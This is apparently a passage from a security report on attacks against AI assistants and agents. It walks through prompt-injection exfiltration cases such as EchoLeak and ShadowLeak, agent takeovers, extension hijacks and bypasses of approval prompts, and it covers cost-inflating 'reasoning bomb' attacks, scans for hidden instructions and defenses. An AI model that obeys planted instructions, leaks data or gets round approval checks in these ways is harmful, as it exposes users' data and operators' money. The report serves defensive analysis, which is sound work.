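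Logs of model calls help an owner find out who used a key and for what. Amazon's standard log records the account and the model but not the prompts, so the owner has to turn on prompt recording separately. Recorded prompts may contain confidential text and need separate protection. Ordinary credentials should not be able to turn the recording off, and any attempt should raise an alarm. The invalid requests that thieves use to test a key should also raise an alarm, because a working program rarely sends them.

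Revoking a stolen key doesn't help much unless it happens quickly, but the Marimo intrusion shows that it doesn't always have to happen within minutes. The attacker waited about an hour before using the cloud key. If the search for credentials had triggered an alarm and somebody had revoked every key on the notebook within that hour, the attacker could not have used the cloud account to reach the database.

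Companies can also use the honeypot's method by leaving fake keys among the real ones. The fake keys give no access and raise an alarm when somebody tries them. A thief who picks one key at random from two real and three fake ones has a 60% chance of setting off an alarm on the first attempt. A script that tests every key it finds, like the one Brucato described, would certainly set one off.

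## Demonstrated attacks on live agent products

Decoys and cloud logs record attacks that have happened. Security researchers also test AI products that people already use to find out what attacks are possible. They usually report a working attack to the product's maker and wait for a fix before publishing.

A successful demonstration proves that a path to the data existed in a shipped product, but not that anyone else found it. A lack of known victims is reassuring only if victims would have noticed. If an attack hit k customers and each had an independent chance d of noticing it, the chance that nobody noticed is

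(1 − d)ᵏ

For five victims with a 50% chance each, this is about 3%. For a hundred victims with a 1% chance each, it is 37%.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could email an employee and make Copilot send out internal data. The flaw became known as EchoLeak and is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains the attack using Aim's disclosure.

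When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches for relevant messages and documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The attacker's email had no effect until an employee's question made Copilot retrieve it, which put it in the same prompt as the company's own documents. The model then followed the email's instructions, picking out sensitive details and writing them into the web address of an image. When the employee's device tried to load the image, the request sent those details to the attacker's server. The employee saw at most what looked like a broken image.

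The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot. Three protections should have stopped it:

- A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions. The email read like an ordinary request to its human recipient, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only one of the ways to write a link.
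- A security policy let the browser load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request, so the data reached the attacker through Microsoft.

The three layers offered less protection than their number suggests, because an attacker with a Copilot subscription could have privately tested versions of the email until one got past all of them. The second and third layers were conventional software, so programmers could close their gaps completely. That isn't possible with the classifier, because it has to judge wording and an attacker can always try different wording.

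Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, about four months after Aim's report. It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations.

Microsoft knew of no attack on its customers that used EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Neither score measures how likely anyone was to exploit it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was real, but no victim is known, so the case counts as demonstrated.

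Copilot had leaked data in a similar way before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user had to click that link, and EchoLeak's main advance was that it needed no click. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024.

A related attack, ShadowLeak, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The request carrying the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company's own network logs could miss it. According to The Record, the researchers wrote that business customers would find such an attack "nearly impossible to detect". For those customers d was close to zero, so the absence of reported victims is weak evidence that there were none. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after the researchers reported it.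 A provider could make such attacks easier to notice by giving customers a log of every outside address their agents contact.

### Takeovers of agents

In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser and other software for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two ordinary software flaws. An attacker who exploited them could remotely control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

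CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless, because other protections seemed to keep attackers from exploiting them. It then used prompt injection to get past those protections, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI does not say how many attempts this figure is based on. If CAISI succeeded in five of ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. If the true rate is 50%, an attacker who could make four independent attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time.

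OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It didn't have to solve prompt injection to stop the attack, because the attack needed both the injection and the flaws. When companies decide what to repair first, they may reasonably put off a flaw that no outsider can reach directly, but an agent that reads outsiders' text may give those outsiders a way to reach it.

The second takeover used a browser extension and did not require fooling a model. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that Gal Weizman of Forever Security built the extension, which could take over AI features in five products. Each product has a model on the company's servers and a browser component that carries out the model's commands. The component accepts commands from only one trusted web page, such as Google's page for Gemini.

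Extensions are not supposed to control that component, but many have permission to change web pages, as ad blockers need to do. Weizman's extension used this permission and another common one, for changing network traffic, to put its own code into the trusted page. It could then send orders as if it were the vendor.

| Product | Could direct the agent | Could read local files | Reward paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
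| Gemini Live in Chrome | No | Yes | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Yes | No | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | $600 |

In Chrome, the extension could also switch on the camera and microphone. Google fixed its flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed its own in July. Forever Security is the only source for the Comet, Opera Neon and Claude findings, though the rewards suggest those companies accepted them.

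Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, distinguishes this technique from prompt injection because the extension supplies the agent's whole instruction. Even a model that ignored every hidden instruction would have obeyed, since this one came through a trusted channel. The victim had to install the extension first, but the malicious add-ons on ClawHub show that criminals are willing to try this route. Employers can block unapproved extensions, and browser makers can prevent extensions from changing the page that controls the agent.

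Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes other attacks to a similar cause. Browsers have long stopped one website from reading another's data. An agent that reads one site and acts on another with the same person's logins can undo this separation. The University of Washington describes a safe page with a malicious one embedded in it. If the browser passes the embedded text to the agent, the agent may enter a summary of the user's information into the malicious page's form. The browser can prevent this by not showing the agent content embedded from other sites.

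### A coding agent and its GitHub token

Coding agents need access to source code, and attackers can steal the token that provides it. In March 2026 researchers at the security firm BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. CSO Online's *OpenAI patches twin leaks as Codex slips and ChatGPT spills* (2026) reports that the flaw let attackers steal GitHub tokens through command injection, in which software runs part of its input as a command. A stolen token can give an attacker access to private repositories and any passwords developers have left in them.

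Command injection, like SQL injection, can be fixed completely, and OpenAI has patched this flaw. Before the patch, a token that covered only one repository and expired when the task ended would have limited the damage.

OpenAI also patched a flaw that Check Point Research had found in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. The flaw gave attackers a hidden channel for sending out users' data. To stop leaks, a company therefore has to check more than the features it designed to send data.

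### Hidden instructions on public web pages

Researchers carried out all of these attacks. To find out whether real attackers were doing the same, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. The archive leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. Google first selected pages containing phrases typical of prompt injection, then used its Gemini model to check whether the text seemed out of place. People reviewed the results.

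Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The real instructions included pranks, guidance on how to summarise a page, and attempts to promote a business. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one tried to send them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and the one example it gives was a site owner's experiment. Other pages told agents to delete the user's files, which Google considered unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

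Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the counts behind this percentage. Chance could easily explain a rise from 25 pages to 33, but not one from 2,500 to 3,300.

Unit 42 reached a more alarming conclusion in March 2026, writing that attackers were actively "weaponizing" the technique. It drew on its own security data and did not say how many pages it had examined, so its results provide examples of the technique but don't measure how common it is.

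| What the instructions sought | Share of Unit 42's cases |
| --- | --- |
| Irrelevant output | 28.6% |
| Destruction of data | 14.2% |
| Approval of content that a moderator should reject | 9.5% |
| Promotion of a site in AI recommendations | 8.1% |
| Refusal to process the page | 8.1% |
| Unauthorised payments or purchases | 6.2% |

Unit 42's report gives two figures for approval of rejected content, 5.5% in its chart and 9.5% in its text. All its categories add up to nearly 100% only with the 9.5% figure.

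Unit 42 rated the severity of each hidden instruction by what its author wanted, because it could rarely see whether the instruction had worked. A hidden line telling an agent to delete its database therefore counts as "critical" even if no agent with a database ever reads it. Unit 42's best evidence of a criminal motive is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad checker.

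Google and Unit 42 disagree less about the facts than their wording suggests. Both found people experimenting with these attacks, and neither identified a victim who had lost data or money. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such attacks, which may explain some of Unit 42's stronger language.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. With two further sources, they collected 15,387 injections. Only 13 were aimed at extracting data, nine of them the AI system's own instructions and four other secrets. More than half of all the injections were meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense.

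The researchers also found that 99% of the injections directly told the model to drop its task. This is partly because many of the phrases they searched for are commands to ignore earlier instructions. A scan like this would have missed EchoLeak's email because emails are not on the public web, and it would probably have missed the wording too, since the email avoided such commands to pass Microsoft's classifier. These studies are good evidence that crude attacks rarely seek data, but they provide much less evidence about careful attacks.

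Definitions can change the totals just as much. Khodayari and colleagues counted 7,887 injections in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page, because they treated every match there as an injection. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a scan of 217 million responses by the security vendor Signals Corps, found 7,959 sites with headers addressed to AI agents but only 30 injection attempts.

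Criminals have shown some interest in indirect prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two live campaigns found by the security firm Zscaler. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. In July 2026 the email security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising injection tools. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) gives a starting price of about $150 a month. The sellers evidently expect customers, but the advertisements don't show whether the tools work.

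Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the clearest theft by a real attacker so far, in which a criminal used prompt injection to steal an AI vendor's API keys. The attack targeted one company's test environment, so a scan of public pages would not have found it.

### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, applies a rule he calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent can leak private data through a hidden instruction when it combines access to that data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send information out. The attack requires all three. EchoLeak had them, so removing any one would have stopped it.

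| Part removed | Effect on EchoLeak | What the employee loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private data | The model has nothing valuable to send | Answers based on the company's files |
| Untrusted content | The attacker's instructions never reach the model | Searches and summaries of outside email |
| Outward channel | The secret stays in an answer to the employee | Outside images and working links in answers |

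Copilot's ability to send data out was probably the easiest capability to give up. Without it, the model would still have followed the attacker's instructions, but it would have shown the data only to an employee who already had a right to see it. Losing access to outside email would have been much more disruptive, especially for people in sales, whose important messages mostly come from outside.

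A company has to remove the whole channel through which data can leave. Microsoft's link filter and image policy were both meant to do this, but each left a gap. The web address of an image, a link that a user might click and a form on an embedded page can all carry data out. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, it limited the agent's command-line network access to GET requests, according to VentureBeat. These requests normally fetch data rather than submit it, but the address itself can contain data, as it did in EchoLeak, so the limit makes some attacks harder without fully closing the channel.

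Better filters and training do not remove any of the three parts, and the companies do not promise to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI calls it an open challenge for agents. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

An email assistant cannot permanently give up any of the three, because its job is to read strangers' messages, look things up and reply. It could give up one part for each task. Suppose that 60% of the furniture importer's tasks involve outside text, 50% private data and 30% sending something out. If these were independent, the share of tasks that need all three would be

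0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9%

The assistant could do the other 91% of tasks with at least one of the three parts switched off. The real share that needs all three is probably higher than 9%, because they often go together. To answer a customer who asks about a late sofa, the assistant has to read the customer's email, open the order and write back. The rule may restrict the tasks the importer most wanted to automate.

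Separating tasks also requires software that tracks where text came from, because an instruction from a malicious email can persist in the agent's long-term memory. OpenAI avoided this risk by launching ChatGPT Agent with memory turned off, which meant the agent could not build on earlier sessions.

Willison's rule covers only data leaks. An attacker's text can cause harm through an agent that has permission to delete files or make payments, even if the agent has no access to private data. Following the rule would not have stopped Weizman's extension from directing an agent either, because the extension could give orders without hiding them in outside content.

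### Human approval

For tasks that need all three parts, one safeguard is to have a person approve each outgoing message. This works if the approval request makes clear what the agent will send and to whom. A request that showed only the destination would have done little against EchoLeak, because the address belonged to Microsoft. The employee would also have needed to see the data contained in the address.

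People also get tired of approving requests. Suppose the importer's assistant asks permission for each of 100 tasks a day, and one request every 100 days is malicious. Checking each request carefully for 20 seconds would take 33 minutes a day, and the employee would see 9,999 harmless requests for each malicious one. An employee who read only one request in ten would catch the attack at most 10% of the time.

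If the assistant asked only about the nine daily tasks that combine all three parts, the employee would spend three minutes a day checking requests. If the attack had to use such a task, the malicious request would be one in 900 instead of one in 10,000. The employee's attention could still slip when attacks are that rare, but there would be time to read every request.

Attackers can also bypass permission prompts. In spring 2026 the security firm LayerX showed that another browser extension could make Claude's Chrome extension share a private file and delete the evidence. AI Central reports that Anthropic responded on 6 May by adding permission prompts for sensitive actions. Within three hours LayerX bypassed them by forcing Claude's extension into a mode called "Act without asking". Other extensions could still give Claude orders, which was the underlying problem.

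At a security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs hijacked five browser agents with ordinary content such as an email or a calendar invitation, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval*, a vendor's summary of research presented there, says that approval prompts did not reliably stop every attack and that the research did not confirm widespread use by criminals.

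In June 2026 Zenity had also reported a flaw that let an attacker create a new agent inside a victim's ChatGPT account. SecurityWeek writes that this agent came with its own approvals and could use services the victim had already connected. OpenAI fixed the flaw in four days. An approval system needs settings that neither the agent nor anything it reads can change. One way to protect them is to require the user to log in again before turning off approval prompts.

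Constant supervision is a stricter alternative. ChatGPT Agent launched with a "watch mode" that froze its work on sensitive sites, such as banking and email, whenever the user moved to another page. This prevents the agent from acting there unattended, but it defeats much of the purpose of having one. A user who watches the screen could still miss a leak as inconspicuous as a broken image.

Approval is therefore most useful for a few actions that are unusual and hard to undo, such as a payment or a first message to a new address. The importer could let the assistant reply to existing customers about their own orders without asking, if separate software checks that the recipient matches the order. The assistant would need approval to write to anyone else. If the list of approved recipients included an address that forwards messages elsewhere, it would have the same gap as Microsoft's list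 of approved image addresses.

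## Experiments on overloading models with costly requests

The attacks in those demonstrations sought data or control of an agent. An attacker can also use hidden text or an ordinary-looking question to make a model do far more work than a task needs. A few such requests can do as much damage as a network flood.

### What makes a request expensive

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

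C ≈ κ × (input + reasoning + answer)

where the three lengths are in text tokens and κ is the average cost of processing one. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, usually hidden from the user, before it answers. The number of steps depends on the question, so a prompt of a few dozen words can lead to thousands of tokens of reasoning.

With an agent, the number of tool calls matters too, because the model usually rereads all the earlier results at every turn. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over N model calls as

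N × P + T × N(N − 1) / 2

where P is the length of the starting prompt and T the length of each tool result. If both are 1,000 tokens, ten calls add up to 55,000 input tokens and twenty calls to 210,000. Twice as many calls therefore cost almost four times as much. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price, the bill would rise from $0.44 to $1.68, though discounts for text the provider has already processed would reduce both figures.

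### How a few long requests fill a server

Suppose a service can work on 100 requests at once. The average number of slots in use is

arrival rate × average duration

If 12 ordinary requests arrive each second and each lasts 5 seconds, they occupy 60 of 100 slots. An attacker can fill the other 40 by sending 8 more ordinary requests a second, or by sending 0.4 requests a second that each last 100 seconds. If each account is limited to ten requests a minute, the first attack needs 48 accounts and the second needs three.

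Other users start to wait before all 100 slots are taken, because requests arrive in random bursts. For a service with c slots, a share ρ of them in use and an average duration of S seconds, the average wait is

W = P × S / (c × (1 − ρ))

where P is here the chance that a new request finds every slot busy. A backlog can clear only through the spare slots, so each halving of the spare capacity roughly doubles the time it takes. With 100 slots and requests that average 5 seconds, this gives:

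| Slots in use, on average | Average wait |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | Almost none |
| 90% | 0.1 seconds |
| 95% | 0.5 seconds |
| 99% | 4.4 seconds |
| 99.9% | 49 seconds |

An attacker therefore gains little by filling the first 30 slots and a great deal by filling the last few. Waits also grow when some requests take much longer than others. If 100-second requests make up 40% of the load and 5-second requests the rest, a standard approximation gives waits eight or nine times as long as if every request took 5 seconds at the same occupancy.

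On a real server, each request in progress slows the others slightly and takes up memory until it finishes, rather than occupying a fixed slot. Users may therefore notice slower answers before they notice a queue.

### From sponge examples to OverThink

Researchers studied this weakness before chatbots were common. *Sponge Examples* (2020) describes inputs designed to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. These inputs often increased both about 30-fold on language models but had less effect on models that process images. The researchers also tested Microsoft's live translation service, where a 50-character input raised the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds.

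*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, notes that the amount of computation already depended on the input in older systems, but that attackers can control it over a far wider range in reasoning models because the length of the reasoning varies.

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, showed how an outsider can exploit this without querying the model directly. The attacker plants a harmless but laborious puzzle in a web page or document that an application will read. The planted text also gives the model a plausible reason to solve the puzzle without mentioning it. A user who asks an unrelated question gets a normal answer, but the application's owner pays for the extra reasoning.

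Kumar and colleagues tested nine models. The largest increase was on a set of factual questions, where OpenAI's o1 went from about 160 reasoning tokens per question to 7,440, or 46 times as many, and still answered every question correctly. On another set the increase was 13-fold, mainly because the model needed more reasoning for those questions anyway. In all five tests of o1, the puzzle added between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens, so the number of added tokens is more useful than the multiple for estimating what an attack would cost.

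A later version of the study tests coding agents on made-up code projects with puzzles planted in them. The puzzles increased reasoning by up to 12.7 times in OpenCode, an open-source agent, and by at most 2.8 times in Claude Code. The reasoning figure understates the effect on Claude Code, whose output rose from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500 in the worst case. The researchers also saw agents write extra files to work on the puzzle. All the agents' programs still passed their tests.

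Newer models were not more resistant. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though newer models may reason longer about everything. Kumar and colleagues ran commercial models and agents on their own test material and counted tokens, but did not measure whether anyone else's service slowed down.

### Direct questions to reasoning models

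Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-sounding questions that provoke very long reasoning. They tested the questions on seven open models and three commercial ones, from the Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families. Responses averaged 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as long as responses to ordinary questions.

They measured the effect on other users only in a simulation, in which one server handled requests in order of arrival, one at a time. When 10% of the requests were hostile, these took 64.3% of the computing time, and the server completed only half as many ordinary requests per minute. If a share f of requests is hostile and each takes k times as long as an ordinary one, the hostile share of computing time is

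f × k / (f × k + 1 − f)

so the result implies that k was about 16. The ordinary requests were short factual questions. On a service where customers mostly run long coding tasks, k might be 3, and the same 10% would take only a quarter of the time.

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) overloaded real, privately hosted servers, reducing throughput to as little as 1% of normal. The abstract is misleading because it gives this result right after mentioning commercial services. The researchers sent those services only limited trial queries to see how long the answers became.

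One of Li and colleagues' servers ran a small model on four consumer graphics cards and received ten hostile prompts a minute. Delays grew steadily over the first 40 prompts, and they inferred that each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes. This fits the arithmetic above, since ten prompts a minute for four minutes makes 40 requests in progress. After about 80 prompts, the server ran out of memory and many requests failed. A large provider has far more machines, so ten such prompts a minute would hardly affect it.

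In Li and colleagues' examples, finding a prompt that drew more than 4,000 tokens from a commercial model cost only about 2 to 44 cents. But prompts tuned to one model mostly failed on unrelated ones, so an attacker would have to repeat the search for each target and perhaps after each update.

### Tool calls that never seem to finish

A limit on the length of one response does not limit how much an agent generates over many calls. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modified tool servers so that they kept returning partial progress and a request to call again with a long input. The tool eventually returned the correct result, and the agent usually finished its task.

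Zhou and colleagues tested six models, using the same tools without the modification as the baseline. The largest increase was in a Mistral model, which went from an average of 87 output tokens per task to 57,255, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase was about 66-fold. The servers limited each response to 16,384 tokens, but six responses could reach about 98,000 in total. Other work running on the same machines slowed by about half. They ran the tests in a simulator with simplified tasks and did not test a production agent.

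Zhang and colleagues studied a less conspicuous method, in which a tool returns unnecessary text that the agent rereads at every later turn, adding to the bill each time. They ran 243 sessions with six families of models through commercial interfaces. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary one.

Their headline figure, 14,293, is harder to interpret because it is a session's total input divided by the input to its first call, so even a harmless agent would score well above 1 on a long task. When the researchers compared four-turn attacks with ordinary four-turn sessions, the attacks raised the cost by at most 31%, and one type had almost no effect or even lowered it. Most of the large bills therefore came from keeping the agent going for many turns.

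Results also vary when other researchers repeat an attack. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on o1, the model's reasoning rose only from about 920 to 1,100 tokens. When Zhou and colleagues adapted OverThink to their tool tasks, it raised one model's output from 260 tokens to 389 and another's from 634 to 12,580. Both groups were testing a competitor to their own method, in a setting the competing method was not designed for. Still, the results differ too much for any single multiple to describe how vulnerable models are in general.

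### Slower service, larger bills and failed tasks

A request that takes a lot of computation can slow the service for other users, increase the operator's bill or make one user's task fail. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, groups such attacks under "unbounded consumption". According to SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models*, OWASP's report distinguishes denial of service from "denial of wallet", in which the attacker runs up the victim's charges. *Clawdrain* (2026), a study of malicious agent add-ons, notes that evaluations rarely separate resource use from whether the agent completed the task and answered correctly.

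| Study | Service for others | Operator's cost | The user's task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues | Not measured | Up to 46 times the reasoning tokens | Answers mostly as accurate as before |
| Liu and colleagues | Half the throughput, in a simulation | 6–7 times the tokens | Not the focus |
| Li and colleagues | As little as 1% of throughput, on private servers | Very long answers | Requests failed when memory ran out |
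| Zhou and colleagues | About half the throughput, in a laboratory | 66–658 times the output tokens | Success 2–19 percentage points lower |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not measured | Up to $3.40 a session | Could fail if the budget ran out |

Zhou and colleagues' success figure probably overstates the harm to users, because they did not count a task as a success if the agent ignored the attack and finished normally.

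*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) argues that an attack can succeed even when the agent completes its task, because the extra cost is itself a harm. Who bears that cost depends on the contract. A company that pays by the token gets a larger bill, and its provider earns more. Under a flat subscription, the provider absorbs the cost. A company that runs its own model mainly loses capacity, which hurts its other users.

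When an account has a spending cap, an attack that runs up the bill can also stop the service, as can happen after a key theft. Suppose the furniture importer's assistant uses Fable 5.2 and reads an email with a planted puzzle that adds 7,000 reasoning tokens, which cost the importer $0.28. About 1,800 such emails would use up a monthly cap of $500 and stop the assistant.

### Why confirmed cases seem scarce

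The attacks in these studies are demonstrations, and publicly confirmed cases with real victims seem scarce. Zhang and colleagues say they do not estimate how common their attack is or what would motivate anyone to use it.

The attacks may simply be rare. An attacker can resell access from a stolen API key but earns nothing by making the importer's assistant solve puzzles. A vandal or an extortionist might want to disrupt a service, but can already rent a conventional traffic flood. The most likely attackers are people with a grievance against AI companies, perhaps including the site owner who tried to send AI agents to a page that never finishes loading.

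Victims may also fail to notice the attack. OverThink leaves the answer intact, and commercial providers usually hide the reasoning, so the customer sees only a higher token count. A 20% rise in a monthly bill could equally come from more users, a new model or a badly written prompt. Even a provider that can read the reasoning may have trouble telling an attack from a customer's hard questions.

Even victims who notice an attack may not publish what they find. A company has little reason to announce that a malicious web page raised its model bill, and a provider may describe the result only as "elevated errors" or high demand.

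Lack of profit is probably the main reason that attacks on large providers are rare. If they were common, more would be reported, because an outage long enough to matter would be hard to hide. Attacks that cause small increases in cost could go unnoticed for months, so lack of profit is a weaker explanation for why few are reported, and the scarcity of reports is very weak evidence of how often they occur.

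### Limits counted in tokens

A limit on the number of requests counts a greeting and a 20,000-token reasoning task the same. At ten requests a minute, a customer whose answers average 300 tokens uses 3,000 output tokens, while an attacker whose prompts produce outputs of the average length Liu and colleagues achieved uses almost 188,000. Anthropic's lowest standard tier has a limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute, so the attacker could complete only about five of these requests a minute.

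A token limit also restricts honest customers with difficult work, and an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. It does not protect a company whose agent has read a planted puzzle, because the provider counts the extra tokens against the company, which might then reach its limit sooner and lose service.

### Ceilings on reasoning, steps and spending

Liu and colleagues repeated their simulation with different limits on response length. The table gives the results when 10% of requests were hostile.

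| Longest response allowed | Hostile share of computing time | Loss of ordinary throughput |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 49.8% |

The attacker still took more than a quarter of the computing time under the strictest limit, which would also cut off many legitimate answers to hard problems. On Li and colleagues' small server, a limit of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. Only a limit of 128 tokens, too short for most useful answers, kept the service stable. Limiting the length of each response is therefore a poor defence for a small server, although it does stop a request from running forever.

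Agents also need a limit on the whole task. Zhou and colleagues found that caps on total tokens and tool calls limited the cost but did not stop the attack, which used up most of what the caps allowed. That may be enough for an operator who mainly wants to avoid a surprise bill.

Choosing the cap is difficult. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that stopped an agent after five consecutive rounds of tool calls, but it interrupted all 60 of their legitimate tasks, which needed eight to twelve steps. They replaced it with a rule that depended on how fast the agent's accumulated text was growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, although a separate spending limit still stopped seven.

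In another test, a fixed spending limit of $0.10 let 13 of 24 legitimate tasks finish. It stopped nine other tasks after nine of their ten steps, so the operator paid for nearly all the work and got no result. When software could check the agent's progress and raise the limit to at most $0.16, 22 tasks finished. The researchers point out that the larger budget alone may explain the improvement.

An operator can also reduce the cost of each step by deleting or summarising old tool results. Keeping the full results cost 21–36% more. When old results were deleted, agents completed only 2 of the 12 tasks that depended on them, but with summaries they completed 10 or 11, depending on the provider. The summaries came from fixed rules rather than another model call, so they added no charge.

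### Fair queues

If a server handles requests in order of arrival, one customer's long requests can delay everyone else's. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) proposes counting the tokens each customer has received and serving the customer with the lowest count first. When a customer returns after a quiet period, the system raises their count so that they cannot claim all their unused service at once.

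Li and colleagues tested a scheduler based on this idea. It let each request produce a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, then paused the request and moved it behind the others. This kept the service running under an attack that had previously overwhelmed it. The scheduler also hurt performance for legitimate requests with long answers, because it kept interrupting them too.

The protection also depends on how well the provider can tell customers apart. If m honest customers and a hostile accounts all want as much service as they can get, the attacker's share is

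a / (a + m)

One hostile account among 100 honest customers gets about 1% of the capacity, but 100 hostile accounts get half. Li and colleagues also warn that several attackers acting together could still cause long delays. Checking new accounts would help, as would giving all accounts with the same payment details one shared allowance.

*Equinox* (2025) argues that two customers can use the same number of tokens and still get unequal treatment, for instance when one sends many short requests and the other a few long ones. It proposes tracking the customer's experience and the use of computing resources separately. But equalizing token counts would still be much fairer than serving requests in order of arrival, so providers don't have to wait for a perfect measure.

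### Detecting unusual length

Detectors that look for suspicious text caught few of the attacks in these experiments. Liu and colleagues combined a check for unnatural wording with a language model that judged the prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of the response. Together, these flagged 1.6% of their attacks. Zhou and colleagues' monitors caught fewer than 3%, and the three commercial and open-source filters that Kumar and colleagues tried caught none. Most of these tools look for harmful content or attempts to change the model's behaviour, which a long puzzle doesn't contain.

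Kumar and colleagues tested a defense in which a second model removed irrelevant text before the main model read it. When the puzzle was closely tied to the surrounding text, filtering eliminated the extra reasoning but cut accuracy from 60% to 30%. With a generic puzzle, the extra reasoning remained and every answer was wrong.

Zhang and colleagues' most effective rule raised an alarm when the input to the model grew unusually fast from one turn to the next. It gave false alarms in only 2 of 1,050 ordinary sessions. Together with their limits on tokens, steps and spending, it stopped all 41 recorded attacks they replayed. Recorded attacks can't adapt, so the researchers also built seven sessions to test the limits, including some that grew slowly enough to avoid the alarm. The other limits stopped those, and none cost more than about $0.11.

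Monitoring the input for growth would not detect an OverThink puzzle that the model solves within a single response. Kumar and colleagues suggest limiting the amount of reasoning in advance, based only on the user's question and not on the material the application retrieves. If an employee at the furniture importer asks when a sofa will arrive, the assistant could get a limit of 1,000 reasoning tokens, whatever the supplier's email contains. Some questions are short but hard to answer, such as whether a 60-page contract allows a refund. For those, the assistant would have to ask the employee before exceeding the limit.

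## Experiments on breaking in and on resisting hidden instructions

An attacker needs no other skill to overload a model. The more serious scenarios depend on how well a model can break into a network and how often an agent obeys text planted by a stranger, both of which researchers have measured.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack or defence skills. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the run counts, and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the medians.

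| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row on this range, so its true success rate there is very likely at least about 78%, though it may still fail sometimes. A model with a lower rate would have less than about a 5% chance of twelve straight successes (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05).

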